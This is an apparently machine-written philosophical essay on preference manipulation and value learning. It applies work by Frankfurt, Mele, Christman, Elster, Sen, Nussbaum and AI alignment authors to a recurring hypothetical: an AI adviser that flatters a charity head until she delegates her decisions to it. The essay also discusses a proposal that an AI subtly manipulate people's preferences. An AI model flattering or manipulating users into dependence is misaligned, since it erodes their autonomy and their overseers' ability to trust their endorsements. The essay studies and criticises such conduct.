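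Other results lend the planner some support. Both groups reported fewer symptoms of smartphone addiction, such as losing sleep or picking up the phone mindlessly, and their screen time came closer to what they called ideal. The group that received payments also scored higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better, but their changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression weren't statistically significant. However, the surveys had helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that the limits would have had less effect without this help. The study also couldn't show where the ideals came from. A person may report a low ideal because she has heard for years that phones are bad for her.

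An adviser could offer the charity head a similar lock, such as withholding its opinion on a dismissal until she had written down her own. If she accepted the rule and kept to it for months, that would be better evidence of a divided mind than a passing remark. But she would see no reason to accept it if the adviser had already made her glad to delegate.

### Watson's objection

Frankfurt holds that when a person's desires conflict, her second-order volition determines which side is really hers. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked what gives that volition its authority, since it is itself only a desire. Suppose an addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants his wish to refrain to prevail. For Watson, this last desire adds to the conflict without giving any of the desires a special status. The addict could even be a wanton about his higher-order desires, meaning that he doesn't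 care whether they prevail. A third-order desire might support the second-order one, but it would need support in turn.

Frankfurt anticipated this regress. In 1971 he answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question remains at any higher level. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want to want it. Watson thought this was just an arbitrary decision to stop asking. If the commitment does carry authority, it makes the levels of desire irrelevant.

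Watson's own account separates desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet and see nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the ends and principles that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. They mostly concern what to do, so the charity head begins by asking who ought to decide about the manager. If she concludes that she ought to, she will also wish she didn't want to hand the decision over. On this account the wish is a by-product of her judgment, so a machine assessing how far to trust the wish would do better to ask for her reasons.

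Asking for reasons is an improvement, but the reasons can go wrong too. Watson noticed that some desires colour a person's judgment while they last, so that she calls a thing worthwhile only when she craves it. He expected her to see this in a calm moment before or after the craving. A drinker has such moments when she is sober, but an adviser that praises a person every day may leave her none. Watson also observed that nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she can reject some only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. She can therefore recognise a corrupted want only by using values that the influence has not changed.

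A gap between what someone wants and what she values isn't always a sign that her wants have been corrupted. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later conceded that people can freely do something other than what they value most. Someone who stays up for a second film, knowing that sleep would be better for her, may fully endorse her choice.

### Frankfurt's later answer

Frankfurt returned to the problem in a 1987 essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", where he compared reflecting on a desire to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could recheck the total for ever, but she stops when she is confident that another check would give the same result. Stopping there isn't arbitrary. In the same way, she can endorse a desire when she is confident that more thought wouldn't change her mind. She is wholehearted if she has no remaining conflict about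 the desire. Frankfurt now held that a desire gets its special standing from a decision rather than from a higher-order desire (MIT OpenCourseWare 2009).

Frankfurt later asked for even less, only that a person be satisfied with her desires, meaning that she has no inclination to change them. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters accepts that both answers stop the regress but argues that neither gives sufficient grounds for personhood.

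Wholeheartedness has a practical use, since a machine could give a settled second-order desire more weight than one that comes and goes. But the comparison with arithmetic also reveals a weakness, because someone who checks her sum on a faulty calculator gets the same wrong total every time and stops with the same confidence as someone whose calculator works. The charity head may be in the same position if she reflects in conversation with the adviser.

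It is also easy to confuse identification with approval. Frankfurt came to use "identification" to mean acceptance. According to the same MIT notes, a person can identify with a desire that she doesn't approve of or thinks trivial. Someone might accept her envy as part of who she is and still think badly of it. If a machine asked her whether she approved of it, she would say no, but on Frankfurt's later theory the machine would be wrong to conclude that the envy wasn't really hers.

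### When the wish is the corrupted part

Watson describes a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and wants to be rid of them. He sees no reason to act on them and thinks he would lose nothing if he never did, unlike someone who chooses celibacy and counts it as a sacrifice. A machine that trusted his second-order desires would treat his sexuality as the corrupted want and help him suppress it. Many people would say instead that whoever taught him to be ashamed had corrupted his wish to be rid of it.

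Frankfurt's 1971 theory gives no grounds for saying so. He set no conditions on how people arrive at second-order volitions, and remarked that someone may form them capriciously and irresponsibly. His choice of examples partly hides the problem. The philosopher Greenspan points out that these examples typically involve impulses that a person disowns as shameful or degrading. She contrasts them with her own days as a smoker, when she felt little conflict about being a smoker as such. Readers easily side with a man who is ashamed of his desire for heroin, but they are less likely to side with someone who is ashamed of a harmless desire.

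The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that neither a person's considered judgment nor her higher-order desires are automatically the best guide to her reasons. One of her examples is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed his society's view that helping Jim is wrong. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds he can't, and blames himself for being weak. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit, because he is reluctant to turn Jim in as a result of coming to see him as a person during the journey, even though he can't put this reason into an argument. A machine that acted on Huck's opinion of his own desires would help him overcome his sympathy and turn Jim in.

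In Arpaly's other well-known example, Emily has always believed she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but once she starts she feels restless and sad. Her feelings respond to facts she ignores when she deliberates, such as that the research doesn't use her talents and that the happy students there are very unlike her. She leaves, against her own best judgment. On Arpaly's account, leaving is more rational than staying would have been, because people can respond to good reasons without reasoning their way to them.

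If this is right, a conflict between someone's desires and her view of them shows that something may be wrong, but not whether the fault is in the desires or in her view of them. A charity head who wishes she didn't want to delegate may have noticed that the adviser has made her dependent. Or her first employer may have taught her that a real leader never asks for help, while her desire to hand over the budgets is a sensible response to months of seeing the adviser do them better. If a machine asked her about her desires, she would give the same answers in both cases.

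A defender of second-order desires can reply that a conflict between a person's desires is useful evidence that something is wrong, even if it doesn't show which desire is at fault. That seems correct, and it is a good reason for a machine to ask about second-order desires, but a poor reason for always siding with them. Arpaly's readers know which side to take in Huck's case because they already know, independently of Huck's attitudes, that slavery is wrong.

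### Guilty pleasures and recommender systems

Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply second-order desires to recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Their paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, starts from the known problem that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. Other researchers had proposed removing the recommender's incentive to change people, or penalising changes that differ from those that random recommendations would have produced. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome being changed, as a listener might if a music service taught her to enjoy jazz. They argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that the system has to learn what people think of their own preferences.

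They sort the possibilities into four kinds:

| | She likes the thing | She dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **She likes having this preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **She dislikes having this preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself has a guilty hatred. A recommender that records only likes and dislikes can't distinguish these from the likes and dislikes a person is happy to have.

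A person may not want to lose a guilty pleasure. Ashton and Franklin therefore add another attitude, a preference about one's future preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender could fail him by pushing his tastes in a direction he doesn't want, or by serving him what he likes now and so keeping his tastes as they are.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could respect people's preferences about how their preferences change by asking for consent. Before showing a user something likely to change her, it would warn her, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it had inferred about her. If it had inferred that she loved 1970s musicals, she could reply that she didn't recognise this taste as her own, and the system would treat the evidence as an anomaly.

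Ashton and Franklin's best reason for relying on meta-preferences is that they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but won't change her wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might. If influence changes everyday wants first, a person's meta-preferences will conflict with the new want for a while, which gives a machine time to detect the conflict. A year of praise might be long enough to change the meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender required to obey meta-preferences could try to change them as well, and so change a user's preferences "legitimately". They don't know how easy this would be, and leave the question for further research.

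### Meta-preferences in Armstrong's research agenda

A system that learns both kinds of preference has to combine them. Armstrong proposed a method in a 2019 research agenda, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The AI would look for small comparisons in a person's thinking, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor", and weight each by how strongly she holds it. Her meta-preferences would then raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. The AI would add everything up into a single utility function, which gives a score to every way the world might be.

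Suppose the charity head's want to delegate has a weight of 6 and her want to decide for herself has a weight of 4. If a strong wish not to want to delegate halves the first number, the result is 3 against 4, and the AI should leave decisions to her. If she feels only a faint embarrassment that takes off a tenth, the result is 5.4 against 4, and the AI should go on deciding. Armstrong intends this, writing that a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, likewise warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. With weighting, Huck's sympathy could outweigh his conscience, which would be impossible if the higher level always won.

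Armstrong's method would also correct some second-order desires, because it removes or qualifies preferences that depend on false beliefs about the world. A man who wished away his sexuality only because he thought the devil had caused it might lose that wish, but a man who had simply learned to find it disgusting would keep his. Armstrong accepts this kind of result, and grants that a bigoted person's utility function will be bigoted too.

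He guarded more carefully than most against influence from the AI itself. Because a long conversation can create new preferences, the AI may ask only short hypothetical questions that leave a person's state of mind much as it was. Some people have a meta-preference to adopt whatever view a convincing argument supports, and the AI may act on it only when the argument is short and unlikely to manipulate them. These rules protect the preferences a person has when the AI measures them, but they can't undo earlier influence. If another adviser had already spent a year flattering the charity head, her wish not to delegate would be gone, nothing would reduce the 6, and the AI would correctly record that she wanted to hand everything over.

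Near the end of the agenda, Armstrong considers people who reject a set of values just because a machine tells them the values are theirs. He suggests involving them in working out the values so that they accept the result more readily. He adds that, if the designers were confident that the utility function was safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it". One reader asked why people shouldn't be left to rebel and change their minds, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. There is also a problem of evidence, because once the AI had manipulated someone into endorsing the values it had worked out for her, her endorsement could no longer show whether it had worked them out correctly.

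## The case for judging an endorsement by its history

On the historical view, a person's approval of a want is evidence that the want is sound only if she came to approve of it in the right way. Anyone who relies on her approval therefore has to find out how it came about, and treat every endorsement as cautiously as one that an AI manipulated someone into giving.

Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to second-order or higher desires can never guarantee that a choice is a person's own, because indoctrination and manipulation may have produced those desires too. Hyun therefore requires that the person's values have a causal history free of such influences.

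Judging an endorsement by its history would distinguish the charity head who is glad because she compared records from the one who is glad because the adviser praised her. Explaining what makes the second history bad is harder.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful thought, values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values. When Beth reflects on her new life of constant work, she approves of it as fully as Ann does.

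Most people want to say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's isn't. But the two women now have the same desires, including desires about their desires, and reach the same conclusions when they think carefully. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs psychological twins and argues that only their pasts can justify treating them differently.

Weimer explains why Beth might not discover the implant even if she reflected hard. The brainwashers can leave her ability to reflect intact and put the new values at the centre of her identity. She would then use those values to judge the rest of her life and seldom question them.

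Mele also uses harsher cases. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he describes a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally nice but wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer and acts on them that morning. Many philosophers conclude from cases like this that responsibility depends on a person's history, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019).

### What goes wrong in a bad history

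Mele's explanation, as Weimer sets it out, is mainly that Beth acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values rationally. Because of this, she is now practically unable to get rid of it.

The charity head's year is less clear-cut. She could check the staffing figures the adviser showed her, but it also praised her maturity every time she hesitated. The praise made her doubts less comfortable without answering them, which looks like a mild form of bypassing. Perhaps nobody, including her, will know whether she could now stop wanting to delegate until she tries.

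A good history also doesn't guarantee that a person remains autonomous in having a desire. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can observe the experience firsthand. She later judges that the experiment is too dangerous and she should get rid of the desire, but she can't. She developed the desire autonomously but is no longer autonomous in keeping it. A charity head who delegated on excellent evidence and then forgot how to read a budget would be in a similar position if she changed her mind.

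Mele requires only that a person lack a certain kind of bad history. He doesn't require a good one, because of an imaginary being called Athena, who comes into existence with an adult's beliefs and values and the power to drop any of them at will. Mele isn't sure that Athena is possible, but if she is, she could be responsible for her first action despite having no past. Under his requirement, a machine can accept a person's approval of a want until something suspicious turns up. If approval needed a good history, the machine would have to trace every want to a respectable origin before serving it, and most people can't say where most of their wants came from.

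Mele's definition of a bad history is narrow, however. It covers recent manipulation that the person didn't consent to and that suddenly and radically transforms her values. A year of flattery falls outside it. Mele describes this as one way to lose responsibility and doesn't claim that slower influence is harmless, so the charity head's case needs a different test.

### Would she have resisted?

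The philosopher John Christman proposed one in 1991 that suits gradual change better. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous in relation to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
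3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Someone can be content with a desire and still fail the first condition, which concerns how the desire developed. Beth loves her work, but the old Beth would surely have resisted the brainwashing if she had noticed it happening.

The charity head who kept a record of her decisions passes Christman's test easily. She watched her mind change, and it changed because of the comparison in front of her. For the other woman, the result depends on how she would have reacted if somebody had shown her, in the second month, a summary of her conversations with the adviser. It would have listed each doubt she raised, the compliment that followed, and each past decision that the adviser had made out to be worse than it was. If she would have been angry and stopped listening, her later gladness doesn't count in favour of delegating.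 But she might instead have shrugged and said that everybody needs encouragement. Flattery as such therefore neither passes nor fails the test, and two people who received the same compliments could get different results.

### Sour grapes

Wants can also change for the worse when nobody is trying to influence them. The social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called this adaptive preference formation. Wanting something she can't have frustrates a person, and a process she doesn't notice relieves the frustration by making her stop wanting it. Elster objects to how the preference formed, whereas other writers object that the person goes without things that are good for her whether or not she wants them.

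Elster separated adaptation from two changes that can look like it. One is what he called character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as the Stoics recommended. The other is learning, in which she tries the alternatives and finds out which she prefers. One way to tell learning from adaptation is to give her back the missing option. If she learned that she disliked it, she should still not want it, but if she only adapted, her old desire may well return. Elster also thought that a want can't be an adaptation to necessity if the person was free all along to do otherwise.

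Suppose the charity's trustees are so impressed with the adviser that they require a full board vote whenever the charity head wants to go against its advice. In practice she can no longer decide anything difficult. Some months later she says hard decisions were always the worst part of her job. Nobody has flattered or deceived her, but this may be sour grapes, meaning she stopped wanting to make those decisions because she no longer could. The trustees could find out by suspending the rule for a few months to see whether she starts wanting to decide again.

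Elster's account doesn't detect the flattering adviser's influence, because the woman it flattered could have made any of the decisions herself. Christman's test may not detect the influence of the trustees' rule. If the charity head had noticed that she was ceasing to want a power she had lost, she might have been relieved and let it happen. Detecting both kinds of bad history therefore requires both accounts.

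### Frankfurt's reply

On Frankfurt's hierarchical theory, a want is a person's own when she wants it to move her. He denied that the history of this endorsement matters to responsibility, and Mele quotes two passages in which he says so. In the first, Frankfurt holds that if a person identifies with what moves her to act, the causes of that identification are irrelevant to whether she acts freely or is morally responsible. In the second, he writes of someone wholeheartedly behind a desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way". He adds one requirement, that the person's desires and attitudes be fairly well integrated with the rest of their mind. Beth meets it, because her new values fit together as well as Ann's do.

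| How the charity head came to be glad | Christman's test | Elster's account | Frankfurt's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| She compared the adviser's record with hers | Passes | Not adaptive | The want is hers |
| The adviser flattered her | Fails if she would have resisted on seeing how it worked | Not adaptive, because she could have decided for herself | The want is hers |
| The trustees' rule left her little choice | May pass, if she would have welcomed the relief | Adaptive | The want is hers |

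The philosopher Robert Kane objects to Frankfurt's view with the example of *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. People there can do whatever they choose, because the community's founder has conditioned them since childhood to choose only what they can have. They are satisfied with themselves and always want to have the desires they have. By Frankfurt's standard they are as free as anyone could be, but Kane thinks their wills belong to whoever conditioned them.

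McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, defends Frankfurt against such examples. He distinguishes two replies to the argument that a manipulated person isn't free and that ordinary people are no different. Someone who takes the soft line looks for something the manipulated person lacks and ordinary people have. Someone who takes the hard line accepts that there is no relevant difference and insists that the manipulated person is free and responsible too. McKenna recommends the hard line wherever possible, though he admits it goes against a strong intuition.

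McKenna also raises a difficulty for Mele by observing that people couldn't drop most of their important values if they tried. He says he can't, right now, stop valuing his wife's welfare. Beth's inability to shed her devotion to philosophy therefore doesn't set her apart from anybody else, so any difference that matters must lie in how she acquired it. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* goes nearly as far as Frankfurt, arguing that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their moral responsibility.

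Even if all of this is true, it does not make Beth's approval good evidence. Frankfurt and McKenna are discussing whether a person is responsible for what she does. A machine that serves her has to decide whether her wants are a good guide to what it should do for her, and she can be responsible for acting on wants that are a poor guide. People can reasonably praise the new Beth for writing a good book and still reply, if the dean cites her happiness to show that the brainwashing did her a favour, that the brainwashing produced the happiness. Similarly, the charity head's staff could blame her for dismissing the manager unfairly, even though she acted under the adviser's influence, and still think that her satisfaction with the dismissal does not reflect well on the adviser.

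Frankfurt's reply does have force against dismissing the new Beth's wishes because of her history. She is a real person with plans, and she would object if somebody turned her back into the old Beth without asking. A bad history gives others a reason to doubt what her approval shows, but it doesn't by itself entitle them to ignore her, still less to change her again.

### The judge may have changed too

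Christman's test depends on how a person would react if she paid attention, and her reaction depends on what she is like. In his revised version from 2007, as Weimer describes it, a person imagines reflecting critically and at length on her attitude in light of an adequate description of how it arose. The attitude is autonomous only if she wouldn't then feel alienated from it.

Weimer objects that a person's present mental structure determines how she reacts to learning her history. If the new Beth learned everything about the dean and the brainwashers, she might resent the dean. But she now cares about philosophy above almost everything, and she might well decide that the brainwashers gave her the best thing in her life. Ann would react the same way if she learned that somebody had done this to her. The revised test therefore cannot distinguish psychological twins any better than Frankfurt's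 theory can, even though it includes their histories.

The charity head's case shows how this could happen without surgery. After a year, a trustee gives her the summary of compliments and belittled decisions that might have angered her in the second month. She reads it carefully and says that the adviser was right to encourage her, since she had been too proud to let go. She reflects calmly and has all the facts. The condition about factors that inhibit self-reflection doesn't obviously help, because the adviser never discouraged her from reflecting but taught her what to conclude when she did.

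The original test is less exposed to this problem because it concerns how the woman would have reacted while the desire was still developing. But gradual influence weakens that test too. By the sixth month, five months of praise have already changed the values she uses to judge what is happening to her, and she may see nothing wrong with another month of it.

Weimer suspects that only accounts that examine the history directly can handle twins. That seems right, but once the person's own reaction no longer decides the matter, somebody else has to say which processes are acceptable. The historical view then loses some of its appeal as a way of letting her judge her own wants.

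### Education and manipulation

Ruling out every want with an outside cause would leave none. As Christman (1991) writes in *Autonomy and Personal History*, no person is self-made, and many different influences explain everyone's values. Ann presumably had teachers, and a usable account must distinguish their influence from that of the brainwashers.

The answer depends partly on why manipulated people seem unfree. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes two rival explanations: the victim lacks ultimate control over her actions, or the manipulation has damaged her psychological capacities. If ultimate control is what matters, education is no better than manipulation, because pupils don't have ultimate control over what made them who they are either. The second explanation allows a distinction between education and brainwashing, since good teaching strengthens a pupil's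 ability to judge, while brainwashing overrides or weakens it.

But bypassing someone's reasoning can't be the whole difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that many everyday influences may change people's attitudes in this way. Theorists who care about bypassing needn't say that it always removes responsibility, and one of Mele's own examples suggests that it doesn't. Phil is a generous man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. A brain surgeon implants the opposite belief overnight, and in the morning Phil goes to help build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Mele doubts that most readers would deny Phil credit for helping.

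Nora Ammann, a writer on AI alignment, has tried to say what makes a change of values acceptable. Her series of online posts, *The Value Change Problem*, begins its main argument with the premise that human values are malleable (Ammann 2023, *1. Premise one*). It concludes that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. "Legitimate" here describes how the change comes about, much as a government may be legitimate because of how it came to power, whatever one thinks of its laws.

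Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and slowly learns to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz but becomes obsessed within weeks when a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it.

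Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it and could have stopped at any point. Elsa's is not, even if she chose her first meetings with the cult freely, because its methods undermined her ability to direct what followed. Ammann thinks Finley's case is mixed. Finley didn't go looking for jazz, and the company that built the recommender wanted to make money, but Finley kept far more control than Elsa did. Ammann therefore proposes judging a change's legitimacy by how far the person determined the process herself and how far she could still slow, stop or redirect it.

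The charity head who kept records resembles Daniel. The woman whom the adviser flattered roughly resembles Finley, but she is more like Elsa if the adviser praised her most when she was about to take a decision back. An investigator can therefore consider more than her present opinion and check whether the adviser helped her or made it harder when she tried to slow down.

One reader objected that some good changes can't allow for turning back, just as someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safest if she can't stop halfway. The reader thought such a change could be acceptable without being legitimate if the person would endorse it both now and after much fuller reflection. Ammann granted that the standard would forbid some changes that are good from various points of view, such as magically making everyone peaceful at the press of a button, but was wary of relying on what a person would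 endorse with fuller knowledge. There may be no single answer, and in practice nobody knows what it would be. Ammann thought that giving up on legitimacy risked something much worse.

The standard also fits some education badly. A child who learns to read, or to share, didn't choose the process and often can't stop it, yet few people call it manipulation. Ammann named parenting and education as cases still to be examined, and called the account a starting point. One could add that good teaching leaves the child better able to question what she learned, including the teacher's values. That would account for reading, but less obviously for habits of kindness, which parents usually hope their children won't question much.

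### Limiting how far a machine may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sketch how designers could build a concern with history into a machine's objective. They treat the person's preferences as part of what the machine's actions change, and they limit those changes. They don't require the machine to leave preferences alone, because they think any system in regular use will help shape what its users want.

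In their notation, $\theta_t$ stands for her preferences at time $t$, layered from momentary wants to lasting values. The trajectory $\tau$ is the course of events up to a final time $T$, including the state of the world, her preferences, her beliefs, what the machine does and how it presents things to her. The machine tries to increase its estimate of her well-being over the trajectory, subject to several constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but the constraints restrict the machine's policy and needn't be desires she actually has.

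One constraint is reflective endorsement:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is with the trajectory, judged by her final preferences, $\theta_T$. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The machine must keep it below a tolerance, $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$.

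A machine can meet this constraint either by serving her well or by changing $\theta_T$ until she is happy with whatever it did. The flattering adviser would meet the constraint, since it would leave her with almost no dissatisfaction.

Another constraint, bounded influence, makes the second route harder. It compares her preferences under the machine's policy $\pi$ with what they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as one that intervenes as little as possible:

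$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

So $\Delta_\theta$ is the distance, by some measure $d$, between her expected preferences under the two policies at time $t$. The machine must keep within two limits:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

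The distances added up over the whole period can't exceed a budget $B$, and the distance at any one time can't exceed $\delta_{\max}$.

Suppose a number from 0 to 10 measures how much the charity head wants to delegate, and that under the baseline it would stay at 2 all year. The adviser's flattery raises it by half a point a month, so she finishes at 8 and approves of everything. The monthly distances from the baseline are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 6, for a total of 39. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 3, the adviser breaks that limit in the seventh month. If $B$ is 20, it exceeds the budget in the ninth. An adviser that kept to both limits could leave her no higher than 5. Her desire to delegate when she judges the year would then be much closer to what it would have been without any flattery, and her approval would mean more. Her approval would still be open to doubt, because a small push could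 be enough if she was already close to approving.

The formulas also allow some changes that they seem meant to prevent. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on how fast preferences move, but $\Delta_\theta$ measures how far she is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the previous step. The adviser could therefore push her the full three points in the first month without breaking the limit. Because the formula compares averages, an adviser equally likely to make her much more dependent or much more suspicious could also leave the average unchanged and so appear to have had no influence.

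A more basic problem is that distance doesn't measure how the change came about. The woman who kept records might also move from 2 to 8, and against a baseline of minimal intervention, her change would exceed the limits too. If the baseline is instead a good human adviser who shows her the same records, she would learn from them under the baseline as well, and only the flattery would count as a departure. Kanwal and Tran allow for this when they suggest that the right comparison in education may be a human tutor. But choosing such a baseline already means deciding much of what separates teaching from manipulation.

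A further constraint, epistemic integrity, does concern how the machine influences her. The machine must not let the beliefs that shape her preferences grow less accurate in expectation. The adviser would violate this constraint by making her past decisions out to be worse than they were. Its praise probably would not, because telling someone that she is mature for delegating involves hardly any checkable claim.

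Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch and leave open most of what a designer would need. They don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure dissatisfaction or distance, how large the tolerances and budgets should be, or which baseline to use. For reflective endorsement, they also leave open how to elicit the person's final judgment, which parts of the trajectory she may imagine changing, and how to combine judgments from different layers if she approves on the basis of her immediate wants but not her values. The machine also can't observe her preferences directly, so it would have to infer both what they are and what they would have been.

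Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for some people. If discrimination, addiction or violence has already shaped how someone's preferences develop, a limit on influence preserves the damage. Someone who learned to want very little because very little was open to her would go on wanting very little, and a machine that might have helped her to want more would not be allowed to. They say that intervention may be needed in such cases, and that deciding which changes are improvements requires further normative commitments.

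## The case for a standard outside the person's own attitudes

Anyone who says that a deprived person should want more needs a view of what is good for her. On the fourth position, people needed such a view all along. Regret, second-order desires and the reaction that Christman's test asks about are all the same person's attitudes. To borrow Wittgenstein's comparison, using one of them to check another is like buying a second copy of the morning paper to find out whether the first was accurate. A better check would use something that doesn't depend on her attitudes, such as her health, what she is able to do, her standing among other people, or whether those who serve her do their jobs properly.

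Comparing a person's regret and her original want to two copies of a newspaper is a little unfair, because the copies come off the same press, while the regret and the want may have separate causes. If they do, one can be evidence about the other. The argument for an outside standard is strongest when a single influence has shaped every attitude anyone could ask her about. The best-known examples of such influence come from research on poverty.

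### The widows of Singur

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in Singur, near Calcutta. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. The results appeared in Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), and the economist Amartya Sen drew attention to these figures in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985).

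Almost the whole gap comes from the vaguer of the two answers: 45.6% of the widowers called their health indifferent, and none of the widows did. Another 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows said they were ill. The two groups therefore reported nearly the same amount of definite illness, which has outward signs, but differed widely on how they felt.

Sen took this as a sign that the widows no longer thought their own discomfort worth mentioning. The answers can't prove this, since the widowers may have been older, or may have complained more after losing the wives who looked after them. Sen's reading relies on other evidence that Indian women weren't unusually healthy. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) reports that women under 35 had higher death rates than men. He also calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched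 Africa's.

Once a person has adapted to her deprivation, measures of happiness or satisfied desire hardly detect it, even though she is still hungry or ill. Sen therefore looks at what people are able to do and be: whether they can eat enough, avoid preventable disease, read, take part in community life and appear in public without shame.

A machine that asked one of these widows whether she had regrets, or what she wished she wanted, might have found nothing wrong. Elster's account of adaptive preferences could explain how she had come to want less, but only a doctor could have found out whether she was ill.

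### Nussbaum's list of capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that any defence of universal norms must rank some objects of desire above others, and that a wise defence will also treat some existing preferences as a bad basis for policy. One of her examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She found the abuse painful but thought that putting up with it was part of a woman's lot, a view she later rejected. A government that followed her wants in those years would have seen little reason to protect her.

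Someone who wants to keep people's wants as the standard could propose correcting them first, by asking what Vasanti would want if she were well informed and nobody intimidated her. Nussbaum replies that anyone who chooses the corrections already relies on values such as equality, and would do better to state them openly. She states hers as a list of central capabilities, which includes bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's surroundings. She admits that many women have not wanted some of these things for themselves.

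To limit the paternalism, Nussbaum makes capability the political goal and leaves people to decide whether to use it. For example, a person can choose to fast only if they have food. Nussbaum grants that this only partly solves the problem, because her idea of choice involves critical reasoning, which plays little part in many people's lives.

The charity head meets the capability standard if she could still make tomorrow's decision herself. If she can read the budget, knows her managers and has the authority to overrule the adviser, her delegating resembles the fast. If she has lost these abilities, she has lost something important, however glad she is. This standard gives different results from examining how she came to be glad. She could fail it by losing her skills, even if she had sound reasons for delegating. She could also pass despite having been flattered, provided she kept her skills.

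### Khader's narrower definition

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development policy, thinks that outsiders find adaptive preferences too easily. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of that name, gives her definition. A preference is adaptive if:

1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
2. the person formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing;
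3. we believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the preference to be irrational or to have formed unconsciously. She also avoids saying that the conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray the women she writes about as mere victims of their circumstances.

The third condition reintroduces the person's own judgment, as a prediction of what she would come to think. Some evidence suggests that better circumstances change how women see their position. Sen quotes Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most said that their families treated them better because they earned, and many thought they ought to have an income of their own. But the women who went out to work may already have been more independent-minded.

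Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They read a choice as a deep preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation, they overlook trade-offs that someone has imposed on her, and they confuse an unfamiliar way of life with a deprived one. Her example of an imposed trade-off is a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and her physical safety if she refused her husband. A value-learning system that left the husband's likely reaction out of its model would infer that she cares little about her health.

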